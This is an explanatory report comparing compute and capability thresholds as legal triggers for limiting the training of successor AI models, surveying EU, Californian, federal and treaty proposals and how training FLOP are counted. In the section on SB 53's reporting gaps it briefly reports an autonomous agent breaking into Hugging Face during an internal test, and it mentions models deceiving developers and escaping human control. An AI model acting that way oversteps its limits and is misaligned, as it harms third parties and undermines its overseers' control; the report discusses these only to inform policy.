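# Compute thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for limiting the training of successor AI models

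## What a rule limiting successor models needs from its trigger

A successor model is the next, more capable AI model that a developer trains, increasingly with the help of its current one. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit when or how fast developers may train successors. Any such rule needs a trigger, a stated condition that brings a duty or a limit into force. Lawmakers have two main options. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which the rule applies. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to automate AI research, at which the rule applies.

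The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

Suppose a developer trained its current model with 3×10^25 FLOP, or roughly 160,000 of those chip-weeks, and now plans a successor at 6×10^25. The chips and data are ready, and a regulator has to decide whether training may begin. The successor would fall under a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, but not under one with a threshold of 10^26, the figure in California's law. The current model also exceeds the lower threshold, so that threshold doesn't separate the successor from what the developer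 already has. The regulator can't learn from either threshold what the successor will be able to do.

Someone might want to limit successor models because AI now helps build AI. Researchers use the term AI R&D automation for the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, or for how much they speed it up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that the developer Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The same month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI had already made meaningful design contributions to the company's most recent models. If each model arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to test it, secure it and work out what it does. Anthropic's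 chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), therefore called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower capability gains, so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are created within a jurisdiction, so someone has to specify that level.

### From plan to release

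Before training a large model, a developer chooses its architecture, its number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and the amount of training data. The developer's engineers can estimate the training compute from these choices. Heim and Koessler point out that the engineers have good reason to get the estimate right, because a run ties up tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore have a compute figure at the planning stage, when capability can only be forecast from earlier and smaller models.

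Next comes pre-training, the first long stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) cites an analysis of leaked data that put the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100 chips. The developer can track the compute used throughout such a run. If the invented developer trains for 100 days at a steady rate, it passes 10^25 FLOP on about day 17, matches its current model's total on day 50, and finishes below 10^26. Engineers also save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Testers can try these out, so from this point they can measure capability instead of only guessing at it.

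A raw checkpoint is less capable than the finished model, though, because it has not been through post-training. These later stages, which include fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), shape the model's abilities and behaviour. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This does not improve its score at predicting text, but drastically raises its capabilities. Anyone testing a checkpoint has to make up for what is missing through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what the model can do.

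After post-training, the developer's own staff can use the model, often before any outsider sees it. For a rule about successors, this stage may matter more than release because the new model can then start helping to build the next one. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic treated the stages separately in late 2026. The company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. It also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve future models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists such speed limits on self-improvement among his principles for legislation and suggests 60 to 90 days.

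These measures may differ a good deal in effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by his group, the AI Futures Project. In the model, the six-week delay to pre-training sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of acceleration sets back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Both estimates come from one group's model and are very uncertain. The small effect of the first measure also depends on research continuing while the training run waits. That condition is realistic, because a limit on starting a run, whatever its trigger, leaves the developer free to improve its methods in the meantime.

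The waiting period also needs its own trigger. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei would apply it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves open how much greater they must be, which test would measure them, and who would decide.

Public release comes last. By then the developer has a final compute count and everyone can measure the model's capabilities, but it is too late to limit the model's training.

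### False negatives and false positives

A trigger can miss a dangerous model (a false negative) or catch a harmless one (a false positive). Moving a compute threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler warn that a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few.

If the hypothetical developer's successor model turns out to be able to do most AI research unaided, the 10^26 FLOP threshold has produced a false negative, and if it turns out to be a modest improvement that threatens nobody, the 10^25 FLOP threshold has produced a false positive. When the regulator has to decide, nobody knows which case applies.

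Capability thresholds give wrong results for other reasons. Testers who fail to draw out a model's full abilities will pass a dangerous model. If the test questions leaked into the training data, testers may also credit a model with an ability it doesn't have and stop a harmless one.

### What crossing the line sets off

How much harm an error does depends on the consequence that lawmakers attach to the trigger. The mildest consequence is a duty to report or test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. According to the paper, only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. Under this kind of duty, a false positive means some paperwork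 and a round of testing for the developer but doesn't stop the run, while a false negative means the government misses an early warning.

A conditional permission is heavier: the developer may train only after it has met some requirement. The same paper would authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky frontier systems. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count the start of a large training run among a company's "go/no-go decisions", and describe arrangements in which the regulator receives notice, holds a veto, or must give permission. In a November 2026 essay Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that safeguards be in place before systems cross successive capability thresholds, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

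A false positive delays a training run, and the time lost to competitors probably does more damage than the cost of the compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff. At that rate, the hypothetical successor would cost about $42 million. Business Standard reported that OpenAI said its own pause in September 2026 had hurt it competitively. The company wants common standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. A false negative lets a dangerous run start with none of the conditions met.

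A prohibition bars the training run outright. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for a pause with a compute line as its primary trigger, and gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. If a ban took effect at that figure, the hypothetical developer could not train its successor model or retrain its current one from scratch. A false positive under a ban loses all the benefits the model would have brought. Nobody would probably discover the error, because there would be no model to test, whereas tests under a reporting duty would have shown that the model was harmless. With a false negative, the developer lawfully trains a dangerous model, and the public may assume the model is safe because it is lawful.

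Some proposals work as a ban until a condition is met and as a permission afterwards. Pachocki, for example, wants developers to commit to common limits that none of them crosses until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger milder, more reversible requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. On this view, compute is an initial filter, suitable for triggering notification, further scrutiny and a few precautions that the developer can drop later if they prove unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues make capability thresholds the key trigger for additional safety measures, including a pause.

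In *Toward a Global Regime*, by contrast, the compute threshold triggers the pause, and capability tests only help regulators adjust that threshold over time, because testers cannot test for risks that nobody has thought of. Pachocki's essay lends this concern some support. He expects further transformative capabilities from coming models, doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The two sides differ mostly over which error they are more willing to accept. A regulator who thinks that missing one dangerous model could leave no chance to correct the mistake will accept many false positives from a crude compute threshold, while one who doubts this has little reason to stop a training run because of its operation count alone.

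### Tests for a trigger

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute on features that a regulator would want in any measure, so their list is equally useful for judging capability thresholds. First, the regulator must be able to read the trigger before making the decision that depends on it. For permission to start training, the trigger must be readable at the planning stage, which is why Heim and Koessler exclude capability evaluations from the first filter. For a rule about internal use, a test at the end of post-training is early enough.

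The measurement should also be cheap, and outsiders should be able to check it. Compute is cheap to measure because engineers can calculate it from the model's specifications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whoever operates or monitors the computing facilities may be able to verify the figure, and Heim and Koessler add that they could do so without seeing the model's design or data. A capability test may require access to the model itself. But compute's advantage in verification is still mostly theoretical. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant runs.

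The trigger also has to track risk. Compute does so indirectly, since more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler grant that every link is imperfect. A developer's next flagship model can also use less pre-training compute than the last one, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer. Capability is more closely tied to risk, but Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious actors can use a model and how well prepared society is. The metrics that track risk best tend to be the hardest to measure.

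A trigger should also be hard to game. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without reducing the model's ability. This argument holds when the developer simply uses less compute, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other ways around a compute threshold, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries.

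Pachocki proposes a shared limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, on which lower is better. Companies could game this limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model that never produces the letter Z would score infinitely badly, since it rules out text that does occur, and could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick, but Larsen et al. think subtler versions are likely, so regulators must either trust the companies or employ auditors competent to read their training code and data. The three still support the proposal as a standard that can improve with use.

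Finally, the trigger has to stay valid over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works today may work less well in a year, and gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy going wrong. Capability tests can also become outdated. Pachocki recalls that GPT-4 had largely exhausted the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training runs grow and algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler's figures show the compute used in training runs growing about fourfold a year up to 2024. At that rate, a developer at 6×10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 in under half a year, perhaps with a model of a kind that testers already understand well. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields, also rises as methods and data improve, so dangerous abilities that once required compute above the threshold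 can appear below it. To correct for this, some proposals count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date.

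## What current laws and proposals use as a trigger

The AI laws in force in late 2026 impose duties based on training compute, but none bans a training run for being too large. In Europe, a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the authorities, test the model and manage its risks. In California, a developer that passes 10^26 FLOP must publish and report. Only bills, official recommendations and draft treaties include powers to stop a run, and their triggers vary far more. Some use training cost or company revenue, while others use the amount of computing devoted to automated research or how fast capabilities grow.

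### The European Union's presumption

The legal test in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is based on capability, though people often describe the Act as a compute rule. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model into a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises automatically as the most advanced models improve, but a developer can't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. Article 51 therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

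Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. The duty can apply before training ends because, according to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute well ahead and so already know whether the model will pass the threshold. The invented developer plans to use 6×10^25 FLOP, so its two weeks would arguably start when it settles the plan, well before the run reaches 10^25 FLOP on day 17.

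With its notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider might have a case if a large training run produced a weak model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission rejects the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model that needs less compute because of better training methods can therefore still fall under the Act, but someone first has to notice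 what it can do or how many firms use it. For a successor, that would probably happen only after training. The Commission may also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Providers in the stricter class must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (including risks that arise during development), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. The Commission's strongest power, under Article 93, is to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, but it has no corresponding power to refuse a training run.

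### California's first attempt

California came closer to regulating training itself. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, the July 2024 text required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut everything down, including the training, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name the tests and the results that would give reasonable assurance against critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer didn't need permission to start training, but starting without the protocol would have broken the law. A separate clause barred commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such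 harm.

A model can meet the compute test without meeting the cost test. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a developer could use roughly 1.4×10^26 FLOP before the bill covered its model. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test of this kind raises the amount of compute needed for coverage without any vote.

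Drafts of the bill from earlier in 2024 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have covered efficient models below the compute threshold, but it would have left some developers unsure whether the bill applied to them. It is no longer in the July text. An early draft also let a developer determine, before training, that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", so the developer's duties would have depended on its own forecast. A later version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027 and added a $10 million cost test for models made by fine-tuning a covered one.

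Opponents attacked the 10^26 threshold as arbitrary. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asks what happens if curing cancer takes a model of that size. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute and supported the bill, responds in the same article that the general consensus is that counting operations is the best measure available. At the time, no public model had reached 10^26, but the EU's lower threshold already covered some systems in use.

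Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts. In his veto message, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He was worried about both false negatives and false positives, so no other compute figure would have met both objections.

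### What California enacted

A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which keeps the 10^26 figure but drops the duties that applied before training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model using, or intending to use, more than 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But its main public duty, a transparency report, is due only when it releases the model to others.

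A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer whose group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical successor, at 6×10^25 operations, would trigger none of these duties, whatever its developer's revenue.

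California's SB 53 could make a company's own promise to halt training at a capability threshold enforceable, though the law contains no power to halt training. A large developer's framework must describe the capability thresholds the company uses. If the framework commits the company to stop development at a certain level of capability, continuing would break the law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. The company can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

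Legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. According to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025), they responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing models below the compute threshold from the bill, and deleting the attorney general's power to adjust definitions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's latest models did not, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar American models.

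How much a missed model matters depends on the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain means to check their claims. For that purpose, missing a model means the state loses some information. The report treats which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape the law's effect, and says the law should not be the last step. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

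An incident in 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules that has little to do with the compute threshold. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). SB 53 covers unreleased models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and damage to property only if it is catastrophic. A model's deception of its own developer is the only incident reportable without such harm. On this wording, a model far above the threshold could break into another company without triggering a report, and lowering the threshold would not change that. The governor responded in September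 by ordering proposals to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26. Illinois has a similar law and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's overview of the new rules, *United States*. All three state laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The 10^26 figure entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above that threshold to the Commerce Department until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

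### A limit on AI that builds AI

Newsom's order led to a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose recommendations come much closer to limiting successor models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a release from the Governor of California, lists a recommended power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

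This disclosure would cover automated research, which a training threshold ignores. Suppose the invented developer ran thousands of AI agents on research for six months and then trained its next model with 6×10^25 FLOP. The training count would be the same as if human researchers had done all the work, but the model might arrive much sooner. A cap on automated research could constrain the developer during those six months, but for now regulators would have little to base it on. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting of the compute that leading developers allocate to AI-directed experiments, so disclosure is a sensible first step.

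A cap also needs a level, and the governor's release gives none. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the authorities could restrict automated research if it carried catastrophic risks, but somebody would still have to write the test for those risks. Under the release's definition, a single human decision in the process might also be enough to exempt a project from the cap.

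The report also recommends an emergency power that could apply to a training run. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The trigger would therefore be evidence about a particular system, regardless of how many operations its training used. The order would take effect immediately, while a court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Al Bayan says that companies' shutdown protocols would include stopping training. These proposals are not binding until the legislature acts.

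### Blocking a release without a written threshold

By then the federal government had intervened against particular models without any statutory trigger. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release its model GPT-5.6 publicly yet, according to press reports that Hashim summarises in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. The government was concerned about the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and had blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month for the same reason.

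This decision was based on capability and came after training but before general release. Hashim calls it a de facto licensing regime and notes that the government had no defined standards or benchmarks for what makes a model safe to release. Officials could act on what they learned about a model without waiting for a legislature to agree on a numerical threshold. But a developer planning a successor could not have predicted whether the government would hold the model back or which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI might have spent the training budget either way. An intervention at release also leaves the company free to use the model internally for research on the next one, unless officials restrict that separately.

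### The federal bills

By December 2026 Congress had three broad proposals to replace improvised oversight of advanced AI: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. The comparison concentrates on these powers and gives no compute figure for any of the proposals.

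MONITOR, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The requirement formally applies at release, so a developer could train a model and then learn that it may not sell it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill in effect formalises the administration's existing practice.

FRONTIER, led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July covered developers based on their size. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi reported from a first look that the bill's full licensing scheme applied only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending, and that the bill included an emergency shutdown power. He also relayed an early analysis that the regulator could move the thresholds.

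The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest towards limiting successors. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, could also require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim and colleagues think that this power, combined with the power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

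Unlike the fixed thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, a bound on the growth of inputs could take into account that the invented developer's successor uses twice as much compute as its predecessor. A bound on the growth of capabilities could apply even if the developer improved its methods without using more compute. Companies would specify the bounds when CAISI demanded them, so the draft postpones the difficult choice of a measure and a rate. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest would be eight times bigger by then.

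Narrower proposals rely more on training cost and revenue. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies only if the system cost over $100 million to train at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under a literal reading, a new successor could not meet the revenue test because it would have no sales from the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to third parties. For both reasons, it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which became public two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

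Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's underlying framework covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. The spending threshold matters for successor models because it can cover a company that keeps its best systems for its own use. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to do so. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei's later outline would put the first check earlier, requiring a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model.

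Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, which Common Dreams describes as AI that exceeds human capabilities. Casar speaks of AI "too powerful for humans to control". Their proposal attaches the most severe consequence to a capability threshold. Nobody can test a model for superintelligence before it is trained, so enforcers would need a forecast or a proxy such as compute to prevent the training of such a system.

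### Caps in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements mostly use training compute as the trigger, and their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling. Aguirre, who defended California's threshold in 2024, proposed a cap of 10^27 in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

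Training compute grows fourfold a year in Heim and Koessler's figures, so the thousandfold gap between a ceiling of 10^24 and one of 10^27 amounts to about five years of growth. The lower ceiling is below the training compute of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2×10^25, so it would rule out new models on the scale of those already in use. The invented developer's current model exceeds that ceiling thirtyfold. Under a ceiling of 10^27, the developer could train that model's successor and then continue scaling at the same rate for about two years before reaching the limit.

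The choice of figure depends partly on how much each author expects algorithms to improve, because a low figure leaves a margin for improvement. The institute's proposal would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so it doesn't rely on that margin alone. Aguirre wants to allow powerful AI tools while keeping out systems that could escape human control, and a low ceiling would rule out many of those tools. Nobody has measured how much compute it takes for control to fail, and the figures reflect different judgements about how much to give up for safety.

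A ban at 10^24 FLOP would also go against Heim and Koessler's advice to attach stricter requirements to higher thresholds, because it would prohibit models that are too small for the EU to presume they pose systemic risk.

The table sets out these rules by trigger, timing and consequence.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Trigger | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | High-impact capabilities; presumption above 10^25 FLOP; designation possible below | Two weeks after the provider meets the condition or knows that it will | Notification, testing, risk mitigation; possible restriction or recall from the market |
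| California SB 53, in force | 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million revenue | Status from the start of training; main report at release | Publication and incident reports; no power to stop training |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | During development and at release | Safety framework and incident reports |
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Similar to California's | Continuing duties | Safety framework, incident reports, annual audits |
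| US executive order of 2023, revoked 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Planning and training | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Before training | Safety protocol and shutdown capability; ban on use at unreasonable risk |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations | Automated AI research; evidence of imminent catastrophe | During research, training or use | Disclosure, possible caps, emergency halt that can include training |
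| White House hold on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Concern about cyber capability, no written threshold | Before general release | Access customer by customer |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Advanced AI models | Before release | Licence needed for release |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Revenue and AI spending in the July version | Evaluation of advanced models | Power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government safety standards; bounds on growth in capabilities or inputs | During development and before internal or external deployment | Power to block release, limit growth and issue emergency halting orders |
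| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | $100 million training cost and $500 million earned from the system | After an incident outside testing | Order to slow or shut down the system |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models, plus revenue or research spending | Before release or during use | Testing and reports; a judge can halt a model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | "Superintelligent" AI | At any stage | Permanent ban |
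| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | Before training | Prohibition above the line, monitoring from 10^22 |
| *Toward a Global Regime*, proposal | 10^25 FLOP as an example | Before training | Prohibition above the line |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 FLOP | Before training | Prohibition above the line |

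## Counting training compute and choosing the number

All the compute thresholds in these laws and proposals depend on counting the operations in a training run. The two main ways to do this are to work from the model's design or from the chips used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods and let the developer choose.

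### Two ways to add up the operations

The parameter method starts from the model's design. When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs two operations per parameter. During training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

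C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Suppose the invented successor has 500 billion active parameters and its developer pre-trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Pre-training then takes 6 × (5×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 4.5×10^25 FLOP.

This calculation counts only active parameters, those used to process a given token. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. If the successor had 2 trillion parameters in total and someone used that figure for P, the result would be 1.8×10^26, and the developer would seem to have passed California's threshold.

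Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Generating an attempt takes two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt and the attempts total 3.75 trillion tokens, this stage takes 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which brings the successor's total to 6×10^25. Counting only the learning step would give about 1.1×10^25 for this stage.

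The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the developer runs 17,500 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds) at 40% utilisation, and each chip has the peak speed given by the Commission, 9.89×10^14 operations per second, the product is 5.98×10^25 FLOP.

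This example uses 17,500 chips so that the two totals match. In a real check, the number of chips and the dates would come from the developer's records, and utilisation would be the least certain figure. The same chips would have performed 4.5×10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 7.5×10^25 at 50%. Reinforcement learning tends to have lower utilisation than pre-training because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, so a careful engineer applies the formula to each stage separately.

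The European Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate to be accurate within 30%. The successor's true figure would then be between 4.2×10^25 and 7.8×10^25 FLOP, all of which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. But a developer could honestly report 8×10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.04×10^25 and passed the threshold. Developers should make their estimate before the main pre-training run starts. If it is below 10^25, they have to keep monitoring the total for as long as they are developing the model.

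### What belongs in the total

The formulas don't specify which operations to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says that cost and compute thresholds are practical only with clear accounting standards, and that several technical questions about what to count were still open. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the Commission may have revised the 2025 text.

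Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training another model. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for data the developer discarded. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, objects to tracking the compute used to generate data, arguing that it has no direct connection to the data in the final training run. That may be true of a single dataset, but a developer that discards nine samples out of ten usually does so because selection improves the data, and that selection requires the compute used to generate all ten.

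Failed runs mostly don't count toward training compute. The Commission exempts compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research, so an abandoned training run is presumably exempt if nothing from it survives in the final model. Partial failures are harder to classify. The Commission's list doesn't cover the case where training goes wrong on day 40 and the engineers go back to a checkpoint from day 35. The five lost days used 3×10^24 FLOP, assuming a steady rate, and those operations did update parameters, but in a version of the model that no longer exists.

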